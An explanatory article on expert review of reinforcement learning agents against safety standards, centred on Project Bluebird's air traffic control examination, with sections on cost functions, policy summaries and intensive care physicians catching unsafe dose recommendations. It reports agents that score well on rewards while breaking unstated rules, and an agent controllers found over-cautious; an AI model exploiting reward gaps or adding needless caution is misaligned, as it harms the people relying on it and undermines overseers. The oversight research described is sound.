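# Expert review of reinforcement learning agents against safety standards

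## What expert review of a trained agent involves

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever brings higher scores. Engineers have used it for board games, recommender systems, robots and the refinement of chatbots. In a hospital, a control room or a street, people already work under safety rules. The score may leave out some of those rules, so a system can score well and still break them. Expert review is meant to address this problem. People who know the field inspect the trained system's decisions, judge them against the field's rules and give their judgements to the developers, who train the system again.

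*Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways people can take part in reinforcement learning into five groups: giving feedback, demonstrating the task, sharing control, answering the system's queries and working with explanations of its choices. Expert review draws on most of these. The reviewer has to judge whether a decision meets a standard that somebody else wrote, whereas someone rating a chatbot's answers may simply report which one she prefers.

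### Agent, reward and cost

Suppose a shop buys a small wheeled robot to deliver groceries along the pavement. The robot's control system is the agent. It observes a situation (camera images, its position, the people nearby) and chooses an action, such as turning left or braking. Its policy determines which action it chooses in each situation, for example slowing down when a person is within two metres. The trained policy is usually a neural network, which nobody can read as a list of rules, so reviewers mostly judge the agent by what it does. A trajectory is the record of each situation and action in one delivery.

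The reward is the number that training pushes the agent to maximise. *ActSafe* (2024), a paper on how agents can explore safely while they learn, gives the example of a navigating robot whose reward is the negative of its distance to the destination, so the reward rises as the robot gets closer. A separate cost function counts unsafe decisions, in this case adding 1 for every collision with an obstacle, and training has to keep the total below a limit.

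Put together, reward and cost make a constrained problem, which the field calls a constrained Markov decision process. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in one line, which in shorter notation reads:

$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximise } J_R(\pi) \text{ while keeping } J_C(\pi) \le \kappa$$

Here π is the policy and κ is the limit. A trajectory's total reward is the sum of the rewards along it, and J_R(π) is the expected value of that total, or its average over all the trips the robot might make under the policy. The trips vary because the streets differ from day to day. J_C(π) is the same average for the total cost. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays within the limit.

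A designer could skip the constraint and subtract penalties for unsafe behavior from the reward, but then she has to decide how large they should be. If a collision loses 5 points and a shortcut through a crowd gains 6, the policy with the highest reward takes the shortcut and hits somebody. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of simulated test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, argues that this puts the burden of balancing performance and safety on the designer. With an explicit limit, she can state the requirement in the same unit as the safety rule, such as collisions per trip.

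A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still fail badly on some runs. If the limit is an average of one collision per trip, a policy with ninety-nine clean trips and one trip with a hundred collisions passes. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process with a maximum temperature, where the constraint limits the expected cost over many runs but does not forbid any single breach. In the speed-limit tasks of CRAX, the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever it goes too fast, and Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its average cost per run, over 128 test runs, is below 25. An agent could therefore speed at twenty moments in every run and still be called safe. This convention is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it is laxer than traffic law. Stricter formulations exist, including limits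 that apply at every step, but researchers most often use the bound on the expected total cost.

### Why a high reward does not show compliance

A high reward shows that the agent does well at what its designers specified, but designers leave things out. The grocery robot's reward doesn't change when the robot rolls through a playground or blocks a wheelchair ramp, so training doesn't teach it to avoid either.

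Published work has many such gaps. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to the reward functions in 19 publications on self-driving and found several widespread patterns of bad design. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. The closest was a set of eight manual checks. One is whether the reward accidentally encourages undesired behaviour, which the review considered impractical to verify by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

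A cost function can supply a missing rule if someone has thought of the rule and can express it as a calculation. Research papers often take this for granted. *ActSafe* assumes the cost is known. The costs in CRAX all come from things a simulator can measure: collisions, speed, height, forbidden contact with the ground, and leaving the permitted area.

Many real rules contain terms that no simulator measures. The British government's draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles, published for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026), call for "timely and contextually appropriate action" against hazards and for consideration towards pedestrians. In an expert review, an experienced driver can watch a recording and judge whether the vehicle showed consideration, for example by not crowding an old man at a crossing.

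Developers also cannot avoid the problem by making the cost function very strict. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, observed that an over-protective choice of reward and cost may leave little benefit from using the agent, while too liberal a choice can raise the risk considerably. Choosing the right balance for a hospital or a railway requires the judgment of people who work there.

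### Limits, norms and evidence

The amount of judgement a reviewer needs depends on the kind of standard, and numerical limits require the least. In the basic training course for British air traffic controllers, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A computer can check every moment of a recording against those figures. However, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) stress in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that safe controlling takes much more than keeping the minimum distances.

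A norm of good practice describes conduct, usually by reference to a competent person. As the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains, British law judges human drivers by whether they drive in a "careful and competent" way. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the same phrase, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. When the government asked for evidence on what the phrase means, respondents gave no clear definition but listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards and braking smoothly. The British agencies for driving tests and vehicle approval have therefore applied the framework that driving examiners use to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter training as an examiner.

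Some participants in the British discussions wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. *Automated vehicles* argues that this would be impractical because early deployments are too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures become available only after the authorities have decided whether to allow a vehicle on the road. The draft therefore relies on observable behaviour, on the assumption that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible, but the document offers it as a judgement, without supporting data. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation was open until 9 September 2026 and the final statement is due before Parliament in 2027.

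A process standard requires the developer to provide evidence of safety but leaves much of the vehicle's conduct unspecified. UL 4600, formally UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that run without human supervision. It is built around the safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. Both the developer and an independent assessor check conformance. The third edition, from March 2023, is still current. According to its scope statement, the standard's requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

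ISO 21448, another standard of this type, covers road-vehicle hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. Its first edition, which ISO (2022) still lists as current but has marked for revision, addresses risk from inadequate specification or performance. It does not cover faults, which other standards address. A driving agent whose reward omits a traffic rule fits this description well, because every component works but the specification is wrong. Reviewers' verdicts on the agent's decisions can go into the developer's file as evidence for or against the agent's safety.

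### One turn of the loop

Suppose the town now requires delivery robots to give way to pedestrians with reasonable care, and the shop's developers bring in two people who have spent years inspecting pavements for accessibility. Their review has six steps.

1. They write criteria. The town's rule goes in, along with what the inspectors know about pavements, and a form comes out, with questions such as "Did the robot leave a person with a stick enough room to pass?" and a list of permitted grades.

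2. They select cases. From the criteria and a large stock of trajectories, or of simulated street scenes, they draw a set small enough for two people to inspect. They also lock some cases away from the agent and its developers. These are the held-out cases, and they wait for the last step.

3. They inspect. Each case reaches the inspectors with whatever shows what the agent observed and did: video, a map, perhaps the actions it passed over. They come away with findings, for instance that the robot squeezed between a wall and a pram fourteen seconds into the trip.

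4. They record verdicts. A finding turns into "unsafe", or into a grade, together with the criterion it breaches and the reason. What leaves this step is a table that a developer can read and a training program can use.

5. The developers change the training. The verdicts go in. A new reward, a new cost function or a list of forbidden actions comes out, and after another training run, a new policy. The shop's developers might add a cost of 1 whenever the robot passes within half a metre of a person, much as the developers of a sepsis treatment system turned experts' hazard rules into penalties in the reward. With enough verdicts they could also train a learned reviewer, a model that judges further decisions in the inspectors' place.

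6. They test again. The new policy meets the held-out cases, and the inspectors either find it acceptable or produce a list of remaining failures, with which the next turn begins.

The last step is to decide what happens to the agent next. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) divides the making of such a system into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. In the evaluation phase, domain experts decide whether the agent is ready, needs more training, or needs a different definition of the problem. Inspectors who keep finding robots wedged against shopfronts, for example, may redefine the problem because they conclude that no cost function will help and that the robots should not use narrow pavements.

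A pass also doesn't stay valid for long if the agent keeps learning. Bragg and Habli point out that a learning program may make different decisions tomorrow than it does today. The inspectors' verdict covers only the policy they reviewed, so any retraining, even just to fix a fault, reopens the question of whether the agent meets the standard.

### When the review happens

Experts can judge an agent's decisions at different times, and the timing determines what their verdicts can still prevent.

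The reviewer sees each action the agent proposes before it is executed and can approve, block or replace it. Only this arrangement stops a particular harmful action, but the reviewer must keep up with the agent, which may make several decisions a second. Retzlaff and colleagues note that an expert can also forbid certain actions during training, which can help the agent learn faster. Bragg and Habli ask whether such bans might rule out the action that would have been safe in a situation nobody foresaw.

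Intervention of this kind can continue once the system is in service, and European law will soon require the means for it. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively during use. This includes being able to understand the systems' limits, guard against over-reliance on their output, and override or stop them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the start of this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws in its Annex I.

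Between training rounds, reviewers examine trajectories from the latest version of the agent, often from a simulator. They can pause and rewind the trajectories and argue about them. Their verdicts can't change the decisions under review but shape every decision the next version makes, so a single well-chosen verdict may matter a great deal. The review has to be repeated because a changed policy gets into situations that its predecessor never met, and the old verdicts may have little bearing on them.

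After training, reviewers judge a finished policy's recorded decisions to decide whether anyone should use it. Independence from the developers matters most at this stage, so Carvell and colleagues had instructors grade air traffic control agents on hidden exercises, although the two agents they assessed ran on hand-written rules and on optimisation, not on reinforcement learning. Recordings show only what followed from the action the agent took, so they cannot establish whether another action would have been safer. Someone can replay the scene with the other action in a simulator, but not with a real patient.

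## Turning a safety standard into grades: an air traffic control assessment

NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over much of Britain, gives every new trainee a five-month course called Area Basic and examines them on a simulator before they move on. Carvell and colleagues adapted that examination for software as Machine Basic Training. They work on Project Bluebird, in which NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute build AI agents to control simulated aircraft in a digital copy of British airspace. According to NATS, more than 40 experts work on the project, which is funded by NATS and UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder.

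Using an existing examination is attractive because its rules have legal force and instructors already apply them to human trainees. Developers who write their own safety test may unintentionally write one that their agent can pass. Carvell and colleagues see a similar problem in research on automating air traffic control, which has gone on for more than fifty years. They think a major reason for its slow progress is that academics have mostly solved a simpler problem than the one controllers face.

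### From the regulation to the marking form

UK Regulation 2015/340 contains the full requirements for training controllers. In CAP 794, the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, sorts the training objectives by type of controlling and adds detail. Area Basic uses the objectives for area control, which means handling aircraft en route between airports. NATS keeps an internal index that assigns each objective a teaching method and a testing method. Aviation law, for instance, is tested in written and oral exams. The practical test, in which an examiner watches the trainee control traffic, covers the remaining 39 objectives, including "Appreciate relative velocity between aircraft".

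An instructor knows what that means, but a programmer can't do much with it. Over the course of a year the team held workshops with working controllers and instructors, 15 of them on the choice of objectives alone, and spelled out what an agent would have to do. They drew heavily on a competency manual from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. Their final list has 64 criteria, of which they put 39 in scope, three partly in scope and 22 out. (That the number 39 turns up twice seems to be a coincidence. The practical objectives span all six competencies of the course, while the criteria in scope fall almost entirely under four.)

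| Competency | What the instructor looks for | Criteria in scope | Graded for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay apart, and would stay apart without further instructions | 7 | Yes |
| Controlling | Accurate headings, timely climbs and descents, allowance for aircraft performance | 19 | Yes |
| Planning | Plans that take future traffic into account | 10 | Yes |
| Coordination | Aircraft leave the sector at the level agreed with the next one | 2 | Yes |
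| Communication | Correct phrases, good use of the radio frequency | 1 | No |
| Human factors | Attitude to training, resilience after mistakes | 0 | No |

Nine of the 22 excluded criteria concern communication, mostly how a controller speaks on the radio. The agents send text commands in a fixed format, so they never have to notice from a pilot's reply that an instruction was misheard. The simulator also lets them send several instructions at once, which isn't possible on a real radio frequency. It updates the flight strips (the slips on which trainees record their instructions) and supplies fixed agreements with neighbouring sectors, and developers can switch off the wind if their agent can't cope with it. The workshops aimed to remove anything that made engineering harder but wasn't part of the core task of keeping traffic apart. This is sensible for an early test, but an agent that passed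 would have shown less ability than a trainee who passed.

The number of criteria under each competency is a poor guide to its weight. Safety has 7 of the 39, but a single perceived safety error often lowers a grade severely. An average over all the criteria would not reflect this, and the college doesn't compute one.

### Maintaining separation and ensuring it

In the course, a controller maintains separation as long as every pair of aircraft is at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. These minimum distances are the simple part of the Safety grade. She ensures separation if the instructions she has already given, called clearances, would keep every pair apart even if she gave no further instructions. Instructors teach this fail-safe approach from the beginning because pilots may respond late and the weather may change.

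Carvell and colleagues illustrate the idea with two aircraft on conflicting paths, BAW123 and AEU666. The figures here are invented. Suppose AEU666 is flying level at 30,000 feet, while BAW123 is at 28,000 feet and needs to climb to 32,000. Their tracks cross at right angles, and both aircraft are flying at 8 nautical miles a minute, three minutes from the crossing point. An agent clears BAW123 to climb straight to 32,000 feet. BAW123 climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, passes through 30,000 feet while AEU666 is still more than 20 miles away, and later crosses 2,000 feet above it, so a program that counts breaches of the minimum distances finds none.

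Now suppose the pilot starts the climb a minute late and the aircraft, heavy with fuel, climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute. BAW123 then reaches 30,000 feet three minutes after the clearance, just as it and AEU666 reach the crossing point. The agent gave the same clearance in both cases, and the first ended well only because the aircraft climbed quickly.

A trained controller would clear BAW123 to 29,000 feet, 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, and give it the rest of the climb after they had passed. If the radio failed before then, BAW123 would level off and fly safely underneath. The distance counter records zero breaches for both this clearance and the direct climb, but an instructor would mark the direct climb as a failure to ensure separation. A reward based on breaches and efficiency could even teach the agent to prefer the direct climb, because it gets BAW123 to its cruising level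 sooner.

A better program can close part of this gap. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a newer rule-based agent from the same project that simulates its plans before it issues any clearance. It varies the wind and the pilots' response times, and also runs the traffic forward for 15 minutes with no further instructions, as if communication had been lost. Mallard is meant to accept only plans that keep the aircraft apart in all these simulations. If the variations included a slow enough climb, it would reject the direct climb to 32,000 feet. Somebody still has to decide how slow a climb and how slow a pilot response to allow for, and the 64 criteria contain no figures for either.

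The project's simulator also has automatic measures. In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) describe several, including counts of lost separation and indicators of assured safety. They still use human assessors because, they argue, these measures do not fully capture whether the agent's intentions were appropriate.

### The examination

The simulator contains copies of the college's exercises, set in a fictional sector called Medway. About 30 are practice exercises of increasing difficulty (Pepper and colleagues count 31). Developers can run their agents on these as often as they like, and instructors have commented on the results in many of the project's design workshops. The examination exercises are held-out cases, which NATS keeps from agents as it does from trainees. NATS has published neither set because the exercises are its intellectual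 property.

A copied exercise is a fair test only if the aircraft fly much as they do in the original. Otherwise, an aircraft that climbs slightly faster in the copy may avoid a conflict that the exercise was designed to create. To check this, Carvell and colleagues took the logs of trainees' sessions at the college, fed the same clearances into their own simulator and compared the flight paths. Instructors had suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles laterally and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change the conflicts. In the three examination exercises, 100, 97.9 and 92.1 per cent of the aircraft stayed within those bounds, and the team inspected the others by hand. Average errors were roughly a quarter of a nautical mile or less laterally and under 40 feet vertically.

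For the examination, an agent controls traffic in three thirty-minute runs while an instructor observes. The instructor knows in advance which parts of the usual course do not count. After each run, the instructor writes a report and grades every competency as fully achieved, mostly achieved (some minor errors), partly achieved (significant errors and cause for concern) or not achieved (major errors or a lack of technique).

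A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether the candidate is satisfactory or unsatisfactory in each competency. A candidate must be satisfactory in all of them to pass. The college sets no fixed pass mark and leaves the assessor to weigh different errors against each other. For every grade below "fully achieved", the assessor reads the instructor's reasons and considers whether the errors were isolated or formed a pattern. A candidate is unlikely to fail for one small slip but may fail for repeating the same flaw in run after run. A fixed threshold would be easier to reproduce and far easier to turn into a reward, but someone would have to decide in advance how many missed levels equal one unsafe clearance.

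The examination runs in real time, which affected at least one agent in the first trials. Richard Cannon, who leads NATS's research on AI and digital twins, described these trials in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers. The team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the examination. The agent then sometimes struggled with long-term planning, and it failed. Cannon blamed processing power and thought the agent's underlying design was sound. He may well be right, but an agent in a control room would also have to keep up with the traffic.

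### Two agents and three sets of grades

The candidates were two prototypes, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after extensive interviews with experts and discussions with instructors. Some of its rules deal with safety and conflicts, and others are meant to shorten routes and get aircraft up to their cruising level. Falcon represents each aircraft's future path as a series of points and heights. An evolutionary algorithm, which tries variations and builds on the better ones, adjusts these paths until they are safe and as efficient as possible.

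Both agents took the examination in January 2025. Hawk took it again in August, after its developers had revised it.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

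Falcon earned its one satisfactory grade because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan, so aircraft left the sector as they should. That works for a requirement that a programmer can state exactly. Good controlling technique is harder to state, and here Hawk earned higher marks than Falcon on the individual runs, though not high enough for a satisfactory grade in January. Carvell and colleagues attribute Hawk's higher marks to its origins in what experts had told its developers, whereas Falcon looks for highly optimised paths that are less like what the college teaches. Instructors may also prefer technique that looks familiar, whether or not it is safer.

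Hawk's developers used the written reports to improve the agent. On Coordination, the January summary listed three cases in which aircraft had missed their exit levels, one of them by so much that two further sectors became involved. The developers gave exit levels a higher priority, and in August every aircraft reached its level. On Planning, the January assessor saw short-term plans but wrote that "it was not always evident that the bigger picture was taken into account". From this comment the developers could learn that Hawk was not looking far enough ahead, whereas from the grade alone they would have known only that its planning was poor. They changed Hawk's logic so that it identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position ahead of time. In August the assessor noted "aircraft being positioned early to allow for climbs and descents" and graded Planning satisfactory.

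Hawk's final Safety grade did not change. The assessor wrote that Hawk kept every pair of aircraft apart throughout, but also recorded one unsafe clearance and "six examples of failures to ensure separation". Falcon's summary similarly lists "no losses of separation in any of the exercises" but several situations in which safety was not ensured. A measure based only on the distance between aircraft would have given both agents a perfect record, but both fell short of what the college expects of people a few months into their training.

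Besides the small number of runs, Hawk's improvement calls for some caution because the agent appears to have faced the same set of three examination exercises in January and August. It had not learned from them, but its developers had read detailed reports on its failures in January. Spotting conflicts earlier is a general change, so it ought to help with other traffic too, but three exercises not covered by the January reports would have been a stronger check.

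### Agreement among the instructors

Grades like these are of little use if they depend on which instructor gives them. To check whether they do, the team assembled 19 scenarios of about half an hour each. Some were recordings of real trainees from the college, converted for replay in the project's simulator, and others were runs by agents. At least seven instructors independently graded each scenario.

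The team reports a mean Spearman's rho of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64. Both statistics measure how similarly the instructors ranked the runs, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The intraclass correlation gave similar results. To rule out luck, the team shuffled the instructors' scores at random many times, and the real figures were well above any that the shuffled scores produced. This test shows only that the instructors were responding to the same thing to some extent. Carvell and colleagues speak of "strong agreement", which seems generous for values around 0.6.

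The instructors' grades showed no appreciable difference in consistency between trainees and machines. This was worth checking because instructors have long experience of the mistakes people make, and an agent's mistakes could have been strange enough to make them disagree about the grade. But the test compared only grades for single runs. It didn't examine how consistently different assessors would turn a set of reports into a final grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory, a step that has no pass mark.

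### From comments to rewards

Neither Hawk nor Falcon was trained by reinforcement learning, and the instructors' verdicts were not used as training data. Developers read the comments and changed the code themselves. This is fairly direct with Hawk, because a complaint about late detection of conflicts points developers to the rules that detect conflicts. A trained neural network has no such rules to edit, so its developers would have to express the complaint in the reward or cost function, retrain the network and check whether its behaviour changed as intended. Hawk's progress is good evidence that the comments contain usable information, but nobody has tested here whether a reward can convey that information to an agent. Carvell and colleagues plan to develop reward functions from the feedback and have experts judge the resulting behaviour.

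Pepper and colleagues report that the project has produced five mature agents using methods that include reinforcement learning, but only the rule-based and optimisation agents took part in the two rounds of 2025. The published reinforcement learning experiments are much simpler than the examination. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control one or two aircraft in an artificial sector.

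That paper criticises earlier work for a safety reward that penalises only actual losses of separation, since an agent could then learn decisions that controllers would call extremely unsafe. The alternative it proposes looks ahead. When the two aircraft are less than 150 nautical miles apart, the agent receives

$$r_s = -\left(1-\frac{d}{150}\right)e^{-(m/5)^2}$$

where d is their present distance in nautical miles and m is the smallest distance the simulator predicts for them along their paths. Take two aircraft 30 miles apart. If they are heading for a collision, m is 0 and the agent receives −0.8 at that moment. If they are going to pass 5 miles apart it receives about −0.29, and at 15 miles practically nothing. The penalty thus starts long before any breach, and the agent gets rid of it by putting the aircraft on paths that would stay clear of each other if it gave no more instructions.

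The formula captures part of ensuring separation. Both aircraft fly at the same height in these experiments, so BAW123's slow climb could not occur. The formula also uses a single forecast and does not allow for a pilot who turns late.

The agent learned by turning one aircraft left or right 10 degrees at a time. A separate procedure combined each series of turns into a single instruction, such as "turn right 70 degrees", as a controller would. In 100 test runs, this agent lost separation once. A comparison agent trained with 37 possible actions instead of five lost separation nine times.

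These are respectable results for an early experiment, but the better agent issued an average of 81 instructions in a half-hour run with two aircraft, or one every 22 seconds. That is about 40 per aircraft, and the experiment's criterion for success was fewer than 30. No instructor graded these runs, but one would probably have criticized the number of instructions under Controlling.

### Later work in 2026

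Mallard has not yet taken the examination either. Kent and colleagues report walkthroughs with controllers and initial tests in simplified scenarios, but the full evaluation is still to come. The project's most recent paper, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), published in November, returns to the two older agents, Hawk and Falcon. Controllers watched the agents on a display that marked which other aircraft the agent considered relevant to its decision, and said aloud what they thought. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, but the study gave no grades to compare with those of 2025.

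Some of the controllers' complaints were that Hawk was too cautious. It had treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one behind it was closing the gap at 12 knots. At that rate the gap takes 25 minutes to shrink by 5 nautical miles, and a controller called it "basically nothing". In another case Hawk kept directing an aircraft that could have gone back to following its own route, which the controllers described as over-controlling. Anyone who turns the Safety comments into a reward will have to watch for excessive caution, because an agent penalised only for failing to ensure separation has an incentive to treat harmless situations as conflicts.

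The partners also planned a trial on live traffic for 2026. According to Karp and Iannotta in the magazine *Aerospace America*, an agent would receive the same real-time data as the human controllers and send its instructions to simulated aircraft, while the controllers handled the real ones. The researchers would then compare the two. In an earlier trial using data from past flights, an agent had controlled traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the airspace above and commented on its performance. The Alan Turing Institute called those results "promising". As of early December 2026, the partners do not appear to have published results from the live trial.

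However, Project Bluebird has released an open-source version of the simulator, *BluebirdATC*. It includes environments for training reinforcement learning agents, and the project is running a competition for agents built with it.

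## How reviewers inspect a decision and how often they catch the unsafe ones

An instructor at the NATS college can watch a thirty-minute run from start to finish, but other reviewers can rarely check everything an agent does. A sepsis treatment policy makes decisions for thousands of patients, and an agent that writes software may leave a log as long as a novel. So someone has to choose what the reviewer sees, and that choice affects which faults she can find.

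### From a single action to a forecast

The smallest display shows one situation and the action the agent chose in it, such as a patient's blood pressure and test results next to a proposed dose. It takes little time to read, and a gross error stands out. But the reviewer can't tell what the agent will do next. In a still picture, the delivery robot stopped in front of a pram looks careful, even if it spends the next ten seconds edging forward.

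A full replay includes the important moments, along with a great deal else. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) points out that a self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour, and that a viewer may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. A replay also leaves out what the agent expected to happen, so the reviewer can't tell good judgement from luck.

If the agent learned from a model of how the world responds to its actions, developers can run that model forward to show the reviewer the predicted consequences. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, did this with a replica of a well-known system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the system chooses doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It receives a reward of +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and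 −100 if not.

The team looked for cases where the policy was much more aggressive than the doctors, or where the model predicted a far better outcome than the patient actually had. They then compared each patient's predicted course with the hospital's notes.

One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors treating patients in her condition most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor. In most simulations, she then left intensive care while still on the drug, which is unrealistic because staff wean patients off vasopressors and monitor them before discharge. Another patient had died of lung cancer and pneumonia. He was alive after 90 days in every simulation, although the system could give him only fluids and vasopressors.

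These oddities led the team to faults in the data. Among simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8 per cent ended with the patient on vasopressors, compared with 4.9 per cent in the training records. This was probably partly because the original developers had cut long records off after 20 steps and treated the cut as the end of the stay. The policy favoured 848 ml because it made no allowance for a small sample. Doctors had chosen that treatment only six times for patients in this condition, and all six survived, whereas 148 of the 161 patients on the usual treatment did. Even if the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would survive about 60 per cent of the time.

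The two patients only demonstrate the method. It works only when a forecast looks wrong to the clinician, so she would miss one that is wrong but plausible.

### Choosing which moments to show

A policy summary is a short selection of clips meant to convey how the agent generally behaves. HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's method, selects moments at which the agent's choice matters most by its own estimates. These estimates are called Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst action:

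$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the delivery robot is at a kerb with a van approaching. It estimates 10 for waiting and −30 for rolling into the road, so the importance is 40. On an empty pavement it estimates 9.7 for keeping left and 9.5 for keeping right, so the importance is 0.2. The method works as follows with the settings Amir and Amir used for the game Ms. Pac-Man.

1. Run the agent through 50 simulated games and calculate the importance of every situation it meets.

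2. Keep a list of the five most important situations so far. When a more important one turns up, it replaces the least important on the list.

3. Save a clip of 40 consecutive situations around each one, including ten that come afterwards, so that the viewer sees what led up to the choice and what followed.

4. After choosing a situation, ignore the next 50, so that the clips don't overlap.

A variant of HIGHLIGHTS avoids repetitive clips by comparing each new situation with the most similar one already on the list and keeping the more important of the two. In the experiment, people watched summaries of different Pac-Man agents and picked one to play on their behalf. They chose the better agent more often after HIGHLIGHTS clips than after random clips or the opening minutes of play, and the variant improved their choices further.

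The formula's Q-values estimate only the reward, so they don't reflect anything the reward leaves out, such as whether the delivery robot blocks wheelchair ramps. The Q-values for parking on a ramp and parking beside it are about the same, so the importance is close to zero and the summary will probably never include the blocked ramp. A reviewer who relies on these clips could therefore miss the violations that made the review necessary.

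*I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a related problem. Two agents that behave alike in the most important situations may produce similar summaries even if one is far worse everywhere else.

Another option is to let the reviewer search for clips. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) presents a search tool for recorded runs and tests it on a simulated motorway. An expert first defines simple conditions, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The reviewer then uses menus to choose how a clip should begin and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, she could request every clip in which the car starts behind another vehicle in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. In a small study, people with some background in AI were better at finding faults with this tool than with a fixed HIGHLIGHTS summary. The tool suits review against a written standard because each criterion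 suggests a search, but it can't find faults that nobody thought to look for.

A written summary can cover more runs than a reviewer would watch. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) turned 50 runs of an agent into written descriptions and had a language model summarise them. The summaries largely agreed with those of six reinforcement learning experts. Participants in a user study preferred the language model's summaries to HIGHLIGHTS clips and identified agents at least as well with the summaries as with the clips. However, a language model may describe behaviour that never occurred, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell. Admoni and colleagues found no serious errors of this kind, but their agents moved around small grids, unlocking doors and avoiding balls. A summary of an agent's policy in a hospital would need to link each sentence to the cases behind it.

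### Explanations that raise confidence

Developers can also attach an explanation to each decision, but tests with ordinary users have had mixed results. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested counterfactual images, which are pictures of a game altered so that the agent would act differently. Participants scored 50 per cent of the maximum on a test of how well they understood the agents. In an earlier study, people who saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of the picture that most influence the agent, scored 37 per cent. But the better understanding did not help participants choose the right agent for a given task, which is closer to what a safety reviewer does.

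The results of *ACTER* (2024) are more worrying. Its explanations give an alternative earlier action that would have prevented a failure. Participants who saw the full explanation identified the right correction in 42.59 per cent of cases, compared with 42.22 per cent for those who saw which action to change but not what to change it to. Accuracy was practically the same, but participants who saw the full explanation were significantly more confident. None of the participants were experts, and a specialist might get more out of the same explanations.

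### Physicians and dangerous doses

Measuring how often experts catch unsafe decisions requires showing them decisions already classified as safe or unsafe. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, did this with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. The ward had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

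Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, she examined the mannequin and chart and prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. Then a screen showed an AI system's recommended doses with explanations, and she could revise her own. Finally, she said whether she would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to administer them automatically. The researchers worded the question this way because a physician may disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

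The researchers, not an AI system, wrote the recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each physician. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a sharp increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves.

The physicians stopped 83 per cent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the 152 safe ones. Including cases in which they asked for a senior opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92 per cent. The fair comparison is 83 with 29 per cent, because the paper's abstract compares 92 with 29 per cent but counts requests for a senior opinion only in the 92.

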